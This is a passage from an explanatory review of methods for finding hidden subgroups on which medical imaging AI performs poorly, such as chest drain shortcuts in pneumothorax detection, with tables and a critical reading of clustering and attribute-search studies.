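| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| All patients | 60,998 | 0.986 (0.985–0.987) |

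Among patients with anemia and lung disease, the model ranked about 19% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.4% overall. Nine of the 13 rules combine two attributes, so an audit of one attribute at a time would not have listed those groups. Eight of the 13 groups involve either nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, so they are not 13 separate problems. Two rows have the same description but different numbers of patients, so one is probably mislabelled.

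None of the 13 rules uses age or sex, although AFISP could have used both. This is some evidence that a search of medical records can reveal failures that a demographic table would miss, but it does not show that the model worked equally well for men and women or for young and old. A group was listed only if its AUROC was below 0.944, and a group as large as all women is unlikely to fall that far below the overall 0.986. AUROC would also not detect a shift in scores like the one between age bands in the Korean stroke study. People who arrive from nursing facilities tend to be old, so age may partly explain that group's result.

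The illnesses on the list also make prediction harder. Nearly all patients with sepsis or respiratory failure are in danger, and predicting which of them will deteriorate is harder than distinguishing them from someone recovering from a routine operation. To test whether the gap for patients with anemia and lung disease was avoidable, the team retrained the model with more of these patients. With 2,000 of them in the training data, the group's AUROC rose to about the level of many of the other 12 groups, and the overall AUROC improved too. The paper calls the gap "largely fixable", which is generous, because those other groups were still well below the overall AUROC.

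To check what AFISP might have missed, the team also ran an older program, Slice Finder, that tests every group definable by one or two attributes. It flagged 748 of 34,716 candidate groups, including all 13 that AFISP had found. Most of the 748 resembled at least one of the 13, so the shorter list leaves out less than one might expect from the counts, and no hospital could investigate 748 overlapping groups anyway. Exhaustive searches also become impractical as attributes are added, since 5,000 yes-or-no attributes produce about 50 million groups defined by one or two of them. AFISP is faster but may miss more failing groups. In artificial data with one planted failure, Slice Finder found the failing group about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%, though with 50 trials this difference could be due to chance.

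AFISP also plots the model's AUROC on the worst 5% of patients, the worst 10% and so on up to everyone. If the line is nearly flat, no combination of the chosen attributes marks out a group on which the model performs much worse than on the rest. This is reassuring, but only about those attributes and the patients in the data. In the paper's example, a model works badly for people with HIV, and AFISP can't discover the problem if the test data contain few or no such patients.

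Image headers can be searched in a similar way. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the recorded details of a set of mammograms. They asked it to suggest what might affect a cancer-detection model's accuracy, then checked its suggestions against the recorded values. This search did identify age, with a gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 and over and the rest. It also identified a technical field called photometric interpretation, which determines whether low pixel values appear as black or white. Accuracy differed by 10 points between the field's two settings. Few auditors would include that field in an analysis plan, though every image header contains it.

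### Grouping images that look alike

A search of recorded attributes would not have found the chest drains in the NIH X-rays, because the records did not include them. Clustering can find such a feature if it affects how a neural network represents the images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. An algorithm then groups images with similar embeddings into clusters, and the auditor looks at the clusters where the model makes the most errors.

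In their original study of hidden stratification, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with k-means, a simple algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of a few cluster centres. They used the diagnostic model's own embeddings to divide the pneumothorax images into two to five clusters, and picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The algorithm had no information about drains, but a radiologist looking through both clusters would probably have spotted the difference.

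The same method did not help with the limb X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%. These differences were too small for anyone inspecting the clusters to tell that the model was much better at detecting metal hardware than degenerative joint disease.

A later finding suggests why it worked in one case and not the other. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of embedding. A diagnostic model's own embeddings were competitive for discovering shortcuts in chest X-rays, but they were the worst choice for finding groups that were rare or badly labelled. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its embeddings contain information about them, but it may hardly represent a subtle sign that it has never learned to recognise.

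### How Domino works

Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, takes its embeddings from a separate network trained on pairs of images and text. For chest X-rays, the text came from radiologists' reports, so the embeddings reflect what radiologists thought worth describing. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, keeping the directions in which the images vary most.

It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. An ordinary mixture model would consider only the embeddings, and a cluster could contain as many correct predictions as errors. Domino also considers the correct label and the model's prediction. It gives each image a score, which it calculates by adding up the following product over all the clusters:

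share × P(embedding) × [P(label) × P(prediction)]^γ

Here "share" is the proportion of images in the cluster, and each P is how probable the image's embedding, label or prediction is for a member of that cluster. Domino adjusts the clusters to maximize the sum of the logarithms of all the images' scores.

The weight γ (gamma) controls how much the label and prediction count relative to appearance. At zero, only appearance counts. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. A weight this large can be needed because appearance is described by 128 numbers, and small differences in fit multiply across them. Suppose each of the 128 numbers for an image fits cluster A 10% better than cluster B. By appearance alone, the image then fits A about 200,000 times better. Now suppose the model cleared this image, and that it clears eight times as large a share of the images in B as in A. With γ at 1, the prediction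 fits B only 8 times better, and the image stays in A. With γ at 10, the factor is 8 to the tenth power, or about a billion, and the image moves to B.

A high γ concentrates errors in the clusters, but the images in each cluster may have little in common. A low γ groups more similar images but concentrates errors less. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the clusters make no sense and raise it if the model performs no worse on them than on other images.

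Domino usually fits 25 clusters and ranks them by the mismatch between labels and predictions. A cluster in which 90% of the images show pneumothorax but the model flags only 40% would rank near the top. Missed cases and false alarms in the same cluster would cancel out, so Domino starts with clusters that each contain almost only one kind of result, such as missed cases.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Domino for monitoring AI already in use, when the correct diagnosis may not yet be available. It removes the label from the formula, so γ applies only to the model's own prediction. In chest X-rays and skin images, this version exposed larger performance gaps than recorded attributes did. At first, increasing γ widened the gaps without making the clusters less uniform. This version can sort new patients' images without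 a diagnosis, but a hospital still needs diagnoses to measure the model's accuracy in each cluster.

### How often clustering finds a known failure

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so researchers usually test these methods on models with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared 1,235 such tests, of which 221 used chest X-rays, 30 used recordings of brain activity and the rest used everyday photographs. Their method, Domino, identified the known group in 36% of all the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some of the other tests, Domino may have found a second, unlabelled weakness instead.

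When a shortcut caused the failures, simply sorting the images into four piles (correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly cleared and wrongly cleared) often worked as well as Domino or better. This fits how Oakden-Rayner found the chest drain problem, by reading through a model's mistakes.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared four search methods on models with one to three planted failures each. On drawings of simple shapes, Domino found 64% of the failures and the team's own method, PlaneSpot, found 88%. On real photographs, Domino found only 38%, PlaneSpot 48%, and the other two methods 14% or less, even though the team had relaxed its definition of success.

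The methods did worse when a model had several failures, partly because they often merged two of them into one cluster. They also struggled more with narrowly defined groups, such as photographs of elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as all photographs of zebras. Both results are discouraging for medicine, where a model could easily have several weaknesses and the most dangerous form of a disease may be rare. Settings such as γ also strongly affected the results, but an auditor can't tune them properly without knowing the failures in advance.

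### Whether people can interpret the clusters

A hospital can act on a failing cluster only if someone can describe the images in it. If the description is "pneumothorax without a drain", the hospital can collect more of those cases or warn doctors about them. If the description is wrong, the hospital could end up trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people can tell from a set of example photographs where a model fails. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs. Some sets came from the search programs Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the students described the kind of photograph they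 thought the model did badly on. The researchers then found other photographs that matched the description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs to test, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the random errors. Its result is encouraging, but more than a quarter of the Domino descriptions were wrong, and the students had no way of knowing which ones.

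Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot sets. Plumb and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of zebras in photographs that also contain people. A program that searches for errors might return only the 10% that the model missed. The user would then see only failures among the photographs of zebras with people, and would conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

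The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions. The students were looking at giraffes, trains and broccoli, so the percentages may not apply to radiologists, who know far more about their images but have to look for much subtler features. The zebra problem would still affect radiologists, so they would need to test any description on all the images that fit it, including those the model got right.

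### Letting software write the description

Domino can suggest descriptions of clusters itself. Its embeddings come from a network trained on both images and text, so it can look for the phrase whose embedding is closest to what distinguishes the cluster. In tests on everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase out of thousands was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

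Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino by adding the text of each radiology report and the recorded metadata to the image embeddings. Their program then lists the words that best distinguish reports in a failing cluster from reports on similar patients whom the model got right. They planted three kinds of failure in models that read chest X-rays and ran each test 100 times. The program listed words such as "tube" and "line" for failures involving medical devices, and its top word for failures involving side views was "lateral".

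The third failure shows how such a word can mislead. The team had given some frontal X-rays the wrong labels during training, and the word that kept appearing was "portable". The word fits because portable machines take frontal images. But an auditor who did not already know the cause might blame the machine, or suppose that the model performs poorly on patients too ill to leave their beds.

Adding metadata to the images helped most when the metadata already recorded the cause of the failure. For the side views, 76% of the ten images most typical of the cluster belonged to the planted group when the software used both images and metadata, compared with 62% for images alone and 91% for metadata alone. However, a simple comparison by view would have exposed that failure without any clustering. For the mislabelled images, only half of the versions tested beat a baseline that treated all the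 test images as a single group.

LADDER, which Ghosh and colleagues used on mammogram headers, also uses a language model to look for possible explanations of a diagnostic model's errors in the text of radiology reports. For pneumothorax, LADDER calculates how the images that the diagnostic model got right differ on average from those it got wrong, then retrieves the 100 report sentences that best match this difference. The language model reads these sentences, not the images, and proposes features that might explain the errors. LADDER then scores every image for each proposed feature and compares the diagnostic model's accuracy on images with and without that feature. The reports can come from a different hospital than the images. For pneumothorax, the X-rays were from the NIH and the reports from MIMIC-CXR.

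Many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, another name for drains, and LADDER identified them as a likely cause. It estimated that the model correctly identified pneumothorax in 98% of patients with a tube and 31% of those without. That gap may be exaggerated, because LADDER uses the diagnostic model's own embeddings to detect tubes. The embedding of an image the model misclassified could resemble that of an image without a tube, even if a tube was present. The chest drain problem was also well known by 2024 and may have been described in the language model's training data, so finding it again is weaker evidence for LADDER than finding a failure nobody had described.

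Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER was about 50% better than Domino and one other method at picking out known failing groups in medical images. LADDER performed less well when AI-written descriptions replaced real radiology reports, and Ghosh and colleagues still recommend that clinicians check its conclusions before anyone tries to correct the model. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a later method from outside medicine, one AI model proposes possible causes of failure, and a second, which can process images, partly checks each proposal by looking for image regions that fit it.

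### Estimating missing attributes from the image

CAPRA, which appeared in July 2026, avoids the problem of naming groups by starting with a list of named attributes. Li, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026) designed it for hospitals whose images arrive without details such as age, sex, direction of view or image quality. For each attribute, a separate model estimates the value from the image. For example, one model might give a 90% chance that an X-ray is a frontal view.

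Such estimates are often overconfident, so CAPRA corrects them using a small set of images with recorded attributes. It first rescales the probabilities, then blends each one with the estimator's track record:

corrected probability = (1 − λ) × rescaled estimate + λ × track record

If the rescaled estimate is 90% but only 80% of the images that the estimator calls frontal are frontal, a λ of 0.5 gives their average, 85%. For eye photographs, recording attributes for 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit, and a hospital could realistically collect that many.

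The team used CAPRA with eye photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. In the resulting eye model, the largest gap was between age groups, at 18.2 percentage points, which was larger than the gaps for sex, camera, focus, lighting and the other image features the team checked. In the skin model, the largest gap was between lesions on different parts of the body, at 50.3 points.

Li and colleagues also compared CAPRA's groups with groups defined by recorded attributes, using the attribute most closely tied to failure in each dataset. They calculated the gaps in this table differently from those above.

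| Images | Agreement with recorded groups | Gap between recorded groups | Gap between CAPRA's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin images | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

An auditor needs an accurate measure of the gap, but the paper treats a smaller gap as better. With only CAPRA's groups, an auditor would have seen a gap almost four times its true size in the eye photographs and about a third of its true size in the skin images. Random mistakes in the estimated attributes would have shrunk every gap, as wrong entries in patient records do. Two of the three gaps grew, so the mistakes were probably related to the diagnostic model's errors. For instance, a blurred photograph could make both the patient's age and the disease harder to recognise. Grouping the chest X-rays by appearance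 alone matched the recorded groups 72.2% of the time, slightly more often than CAPRA did.

CAPRA also can't reveal a feature that nobody listed. It could have estimated which NIH images showed a chest drain, but only after someone had suspected drains and labelled some examples. It might then have saved a radiologist from labelling the rest.

The team then tested whether CAPRA's groups could help developers train models that do better on their worst group. They combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on each of the three kinds of image. Accuracy on the worst group improved in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy, which counts each diagnosis equally, improved in 11. The largest improvements were in a method that the paper describes as poorly suited to missing metadata. On chest X-rays, CAPRA made the best model worse, reducing its balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%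 and its accuracy on the worst group from 77.7% to 74.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that this model had already captured most of the differences between groups. A developer could detect such a drop only by testing both versions on patients whose attributes are recorded.

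## Experiments that plant, balance or retrain

A cluster full of chest drains suggests that a model relies on drains, but patients with drains may also be sicker or more often lying down. To test a suspected cause, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's performance changes. Some have added artificial features to X-rays, so that they know the right answer in advance. Others have balanced a real feature in the test set or retrained the model.

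### Planting an artefact

Bissoto and colleagues tested their version of Domino on X-rays with planted artefacts. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart after adding two artefacts to the images, a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and bright vertical lines. They added each artefact to a share p of the diseased images and a share 1 − p of the others, setting p at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. At 0.8, a diseased image was four times as likely to carry the tag as one without the disease. In the test set, each artefact appeared in half of the images regardless of diagnosis, so a model that relied on it would make mistakes.

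The team treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. An audit by the lines showed a gap that grew with p, but it missed much larger gaps caused by the tag. Domino had no information about either artefact, yet accuracy within its clusters reflected the model's true accuracy on the hidden groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a follow-up with p at 0.8, found that the clusters separated all four combinations of tag and lines with only mild mixing.

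Comparing test images with and without lines was bound to miss the tag, because the team had added the two artefacts independently and the tag was equally common in both sets. The experiment is more useful as evidence that clustering can recover a group like the tagged images.

The test was easy, however. The tag always sits in the same corner, so even a network trained on everyday photographs, like the one that supplied the embeddings, can represent it. The team also added the artefacts at random, whereas a real drain tends to come with a sicker patient, which makes it harder to tell what the members of a cluster have in common. The follow-up calls the test a sanity check and describes the artefacts as "highly impactful features by design". The team also set the weight γ partly by checking how cleanly the clusters matched known attributes, including the artefacts, and that check is impossible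 for an unrecorded feature.

Some real shortcuts extend beyond a single spot in the image. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's confidence developed through its successive layers. Drains seemed to affect confidence in the later layers. When the team compared images from two makes of scanner, confidence rose in the earlier layers, as it might if the model were responding to noise spread across the whole image. That evidence is thin, because one of the scanners supplied only four of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. But if models do use such noise, a person looking through a cluster would find it much harder to notice than a tag.

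A more realistic experiment varies how often a real device accompanies the disease. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) did this with pacemakers in images of enlarged hearts and with drains in images of pneumothorax. The table gives each model's AUROC on test images with the same pattern as its training data and on a balanced set.

| Diseased training images with the device | Pacemaker, same pattern | Pacemaker, balanced | Drain, same pattern | Drain, balanced |
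|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The models that scored best on data like their training data scored worst on balanced data. The researchers also used an image generator to erase the pacemakers from test images. This lowered the first model's average score for an enlarged heart by 0.40 and the second's by 0.14, and left the third's almost unchanged. Comparing two versions of the same X-ray gives more direct evidence of a cause than comparing different patients. The evidence still depends on the generator removing only the pacemaker, and the researchers warn that a generator may also alter signs of the disease.

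At 75%, the loss on balanced data was only 0.02 for pacemakers and zero for drains. A moderate correlation with a real device may therefore do much less damage than the extreme one.

### Why pneumothorax models differ by sex

Larrazabal and colleagues showed that a shortage of one sex in the training data can create a performance gap between the sexes, but some gaps remained when they trained on equal numbers of men and women. One proposed explanation is that breast tissue, which absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs underexposed, might make disease harder to detect in women.

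Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether breasts cause the performance gap between the sexes by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which left only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also found that models detected pneumothorax better in men in the NIH data and better in women in CheXpert, whatever the proportion of women in the training data. If anatomy caused the gap, it should favor the same sex in both collections. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, so something about those images mattered more than which collection the model was trained on.

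Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, then searched for the cause with their own clustering program. It used the diagnostic model's embeddings and ranked clusters by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. The best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed chest drains, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already identified as a shortcut. Olesen and colleagues compared how common drains were in each sex, using labels collected by other researchers.

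| Images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures would explain why the gap between the sexes reverses from one collection to the other. A model that treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax will find more of the cases with drains, and in the NIH data those patients are more often men. In CheXpert, drains are equally common among men and women with pneumothorax but more common among men without it, so the model will give more men misleadingly high scores. In both collections and both sexes, the model did give higher scores for pneumothorax when the image showed a drain.

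To test the explanation, the team measured AUROC by sex in CheXpert twice. The difference between men and women was significant with drains at their natural frequency (p below 0.001), but not in a test set where drains were equally common in both sexes (p above 0.1). They concluded that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

The second result does not show that the gap had disappeared. Both p-values come from comparing ten AUROCs for men with ten for women, one from each of ten random divisions of the data. But only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so all ten comparisons used the same small pool of patients. The first p-value therefore shows that the gap did not depend on a lucky division of the training data, but it does not show that the gap would appear in other patients.

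As a rough calculation, suppose the model scores a pneumothorax image above a drain-free image without the disease 85% of the time, but above one with a drain only 55% of the time, a difference of 0.30. Because drains were 8.3 percentage points more common among men without pneumothorax than among women without it, women's AUROC would be about 0.025 higher than men's (0.083 × 0.30). If the 972 images were evenly divided by sex and diagnosis and the AUROC was about 0.75, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be about ±0.06. An estimate of how much the gap shrank, with an interval that allowed for the choice of patients, would be more useful than two p-values, one above a threshold and one below it.

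In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) did account for chance in which patients were sampled, by repeatedly resampling patients together with all of their images. They found a significant sex difference in AUROC in only one chest X-ray dataset, which was neither CheXpert nor NIH. This does not refute the earlier studies, because Lotfinia and colleagues tested different models, kept several images per patient and corrected for the number of models, so they could have missed a gap of 0.025. But the result suggests that sex gaps in AUROC are usually small compared with the variation between patients.

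The drain labels are another weakness. Those for CheXpert came from non-experts and first appeared in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022). They exclude images on which the labellers disagreed, so the rest may not be typical. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge that, according to the labels they used, fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH data had a drain, against 80% in Oakden-Rayner's test set. Automatic labels may be worse. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH images and found drains in three that software had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but random errors of this kind would not explain the result in CheXpert, because they would make the balancing less complete and leave more of the gap.

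The best and worst clusters also differed in which other illnesses the patients had. Olesen and colleagues say this could instead explain the gap, although they think drains account for most of it. Balancing the share of drains cannot fully separate the two explanations, because it may also make the men and women more similar in how ill they are. Olesen and colleagues could not repeat the balancing on the NIH data, where images without pneumothorax had no drain labels. There, the evidence that drains contribute to the gap is the model's higher confidence when a drain is present and the direction of the gap.

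The clustering program also led the team to a shortcut they had not known about. In a model that detects atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, they noticed that the best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed ECG cables. They labelled only 400 images, 100 from each cluster. Among images without atelectasis, 95% of those in the worst cluster had cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among images with atelectasis, the pattern reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst cluster and 99% of the best, as one would expect if the model used cables as a sign of disease. The evidence linking this shortcut to sex is much weaker, because the team did not report how common cables were in men and women or repeat the test with cables balanced.

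### Choosing groups for a repair

If drains cause a sex gap, trying to fix it by treating men and women as the groups to equalise may be wasted effort. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with an experiment modelled on the work of Olesen and colleagues. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert images chosen so that pacemakers went with the disease. Both were present or both absent in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of those of the other. In the test set, pacemakers and the disease were unrelated. Accuracy fell from 90% on data like the training set to 66% on the test set, where it differed by 5 points between the sexes.

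The team repeated this with images of digits, photographs of faces and online comments, using other attributes in place of sex and pacemakers. They then applied four repair methods to each dataset, dividing the data into groups in different ways. Grouping by the attribute that showed the gap, such as sex, made overall performance worse than no repair in 10 of the 16 experiments. The table shows the results for two of the methods, averaged over the four datasets.

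| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The attribute that shows the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Artefact and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Artefact, diagnosis and the attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Both methods give some groups more weight during training, which helps only if the groups separate the images that follow the shortcut from those that break it. The pacemaker and diagnosis matched in 87.5% of the training images, and giving men and women equal weight leaves that figure unchanged. Giving the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis equal weight raises the share of diseased patients without a pacemaker from about 6% to a quarter, and the pacemaker no longer predicts the disease. Including sex in the groups as well gave the best results, because the four combinations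 contained different proportions of men and women.

The averages overstate how much the repair narrowed the sex gap in X-rays, because most of the reduction came from the digits, where the gap started at 19 points. In the X-rays it started at 5.1 points, and no choice of groups brought it below 3.3 with either method. Accuracy for the worse-off sex did improve, from 63% to as much as 70%. The team had also made sure that sex was not the cause of the gap in this experiment. If a model does badly on women because it was trained on too few of them, adding more women to the training data could still be the right repair, as the results of Larrazabal and colleagues suggest.

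An auditor who doesn't know the cause could try retraining with a discovered cluster instead. The groups may not need to be perfect, since Alloula and colleagues found that reweighting by artefact and diagnosis still worked about as well when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* tried this with a model that detects enlarged hearts. One of the clusters where the model did worst contained many pacemakers, and the model was right on 76% of the images in it, compared with 87% overall. The researchers marked which images belonged to this cluster and retrained the model with groupDRO, a method that gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The researchers used pacemaker labels only to measure this change, not to find the cluster or retrain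 the model.

But the pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images. Even if all 200 showed pacemakers and half of those patients had enlarged hearts, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The gain is roughly six more correct answers. Because both models read the same images, its significance depends on how many answers changed. If the new model corrected six errors and made no new ones, the improvement would just reach significance (p = 0.03), but if it corrected seven and made one new error, it would not (p = 0.07). If it corrected 18 and made 12 new ones, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8. Chance in training adds more uncertainty. When Alloula and colleagues trained the same X-ray model three times, its accuracy on the worse-off pacemaker group had a standard deviation of 2 points. The paper presents the retraining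 as a proof of concept, and the test was too small to show that the repair worked.

A developer who already knows that drains are the problem can correct for them. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a model on CheXpert images in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together. They tested it on the hardest comparison, between pneumothorax patients without a drain and other patients with one. The AUROC was 0.23, so the model usually ranked the wrong patient higher. Adjusting the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, raised the AUROC to 0.73 without retraining. The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut.

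The adjustment also lowered the model's AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on the easy comparison, between pneumothorax patients with a drain and other patients without one. The balanced test set had only 100 images, so 0.73 is imprecise, though the rise from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance. To use this method, a hospital would have to know whether each new image shows a drain. Kina and Petersen measured the results by drain and not by sex, so we can't tell from their study whether the repair would also close a sex gap.

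### What a sex gap can mean

A model's performance can differ between male and female patients without sex being the cause. An audit by sex is right to report such a gap even if it comes from chest drains, and Alloula and colleagues recommend changing the groups used to repair a model, not those used to evaluate it. But the gap alone does not establish that male and female lungs differ in ways that affect the model, or that the training data need more of one sex.

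The cause also affects how far the result applies. If a gap depends on how often doctors at one hospital place drains in men and women, it could shrink, disappear or reverse at another hospital, or at the same one after treatment changes.

A small performance gap between male and female patients is not evidence that a model detects pneumothorax without relying on chest drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined several models trained on images paired with text. Their performance varied with patients' age but was more even across the other attributes tested, including sex. All of them detected pneumothorax better in images with drains than in images without them.

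## Direct comparisons of recorded and discovered groups

Bissoto and colleagues, a team based mainly in Bern, Switzerland, have divided the same models' test results both by recorded attributes and into groups discovered by software. Their first comparison, released in March 2025, used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The second, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, followed in October 2026 and examines chest X-rays in more detail. In both papers, performance gaps are larger between discovered groups than between recorded ones, but much of the difference comes from how the software forms its groups.

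### One model, two sets of groups

For the October study, the team trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on CheXpert Plus, an expanded version of the Stanford collection with unusually full records. They used 178,684 images for training, 22,263 to fit the clusters and 22,281 for testing. The model classified 87% of the test images correctly. But at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 47% of the enlarged hearts and wrongly flagged 6% of the images without one.

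The team first divided the test results by recorded attributes. The table shows some of these groups.

| Recorded group | Images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13,134 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Women | 9,127 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Under 60 | 10,032 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Over 60 | 12,229 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| White patients | 12,635 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
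| PA projection | 2,960 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| AP projection | 16,032 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

In a PA image the X-rays pass through the patient from back to front. In an AP image they pass from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger.

The model's accuracy differed by one point between men and women and by seven points between the two age groups. Sensitivity differed most by race. The model caught 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients. It also raised more false alarms in Black patients (11% against 6%), while its AUROC was almost the same for both groups. It therefore seems to give Black patients higher scores, much as the Korean stroke model did with older patients.

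The team reported results for 17 recorded groups, including some defined by other illnesses. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 in patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) to 0.95 in those with pneumothorax. Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60, though the lowest figure has a margin of error of ±0.25.

The team then used their simplified version of Domino, which groups images by appearance and the model's predictions. It produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. To describe each group, the team looked for recorded attributes that were more or less common in it than in the rest of the test set. The table shows seven of the 15 groups.

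| Discovered group | Distinguishing features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, PA projection, positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, support devices, positive predictions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A13 | Side views | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index (BMI) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
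| A11 | Negative predictions, otherwise unknown | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| A7 | PA projection, otherwise unknown | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Across the 15 discovered groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98. Accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images in 11 of these groups, compared with 8 of the 17 recorded groups. The features most strongly associated with the discovered groups were the view (frontal or side), the projection and the presence of devices such as tubes.

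Some of these groups do show differences in accuracy that comparisons by recorded attribute miss. The model was right on 87% of frontal views and 87% of side views, so an auditor comparing the two would see no gap. The software divided the side views into three groups, on which the model's accuracy was 83%, 85% and 91%.

In the March 2025 study, Bissoto and colleagues found more extreme results. On the same X-ray collection, they repeatedly found groups for which accuracy was below 60%, while accuracy for most groups was near 90%. On the skin photographs, they found a group for which accuracy was only 5%.

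### Groups formed from the model's own answers

A5, the worst X-ray group in the October study, is less alarming than its 61% accuracy makes it seem. The model flagged almost every image in the group, whether or not it showed an enlarged heart, so its accuracy must be close to the share of images that do show one, which is also 61%.

Any model will produce a group like this if an auditor sorts images by its answers. Suppose the auditor puts the images the model flagged in one pile and those it cleared in another, without looking at any of them. Sensitivity is then 100% in the first pile and 0% in the second, by definition. The overall results imply that about 15% of the test images show an enlarged heart, which is enough to calculate the accuracy in each pile. The auditor can also estimate the AUROC by assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the condition.

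| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged images (calculated) | about 0.58 | 1 | 0 | about 0.69 |
| A5 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| All cleared images (calculated) | about 0.91 | 0 | 1 | about 0.79 |
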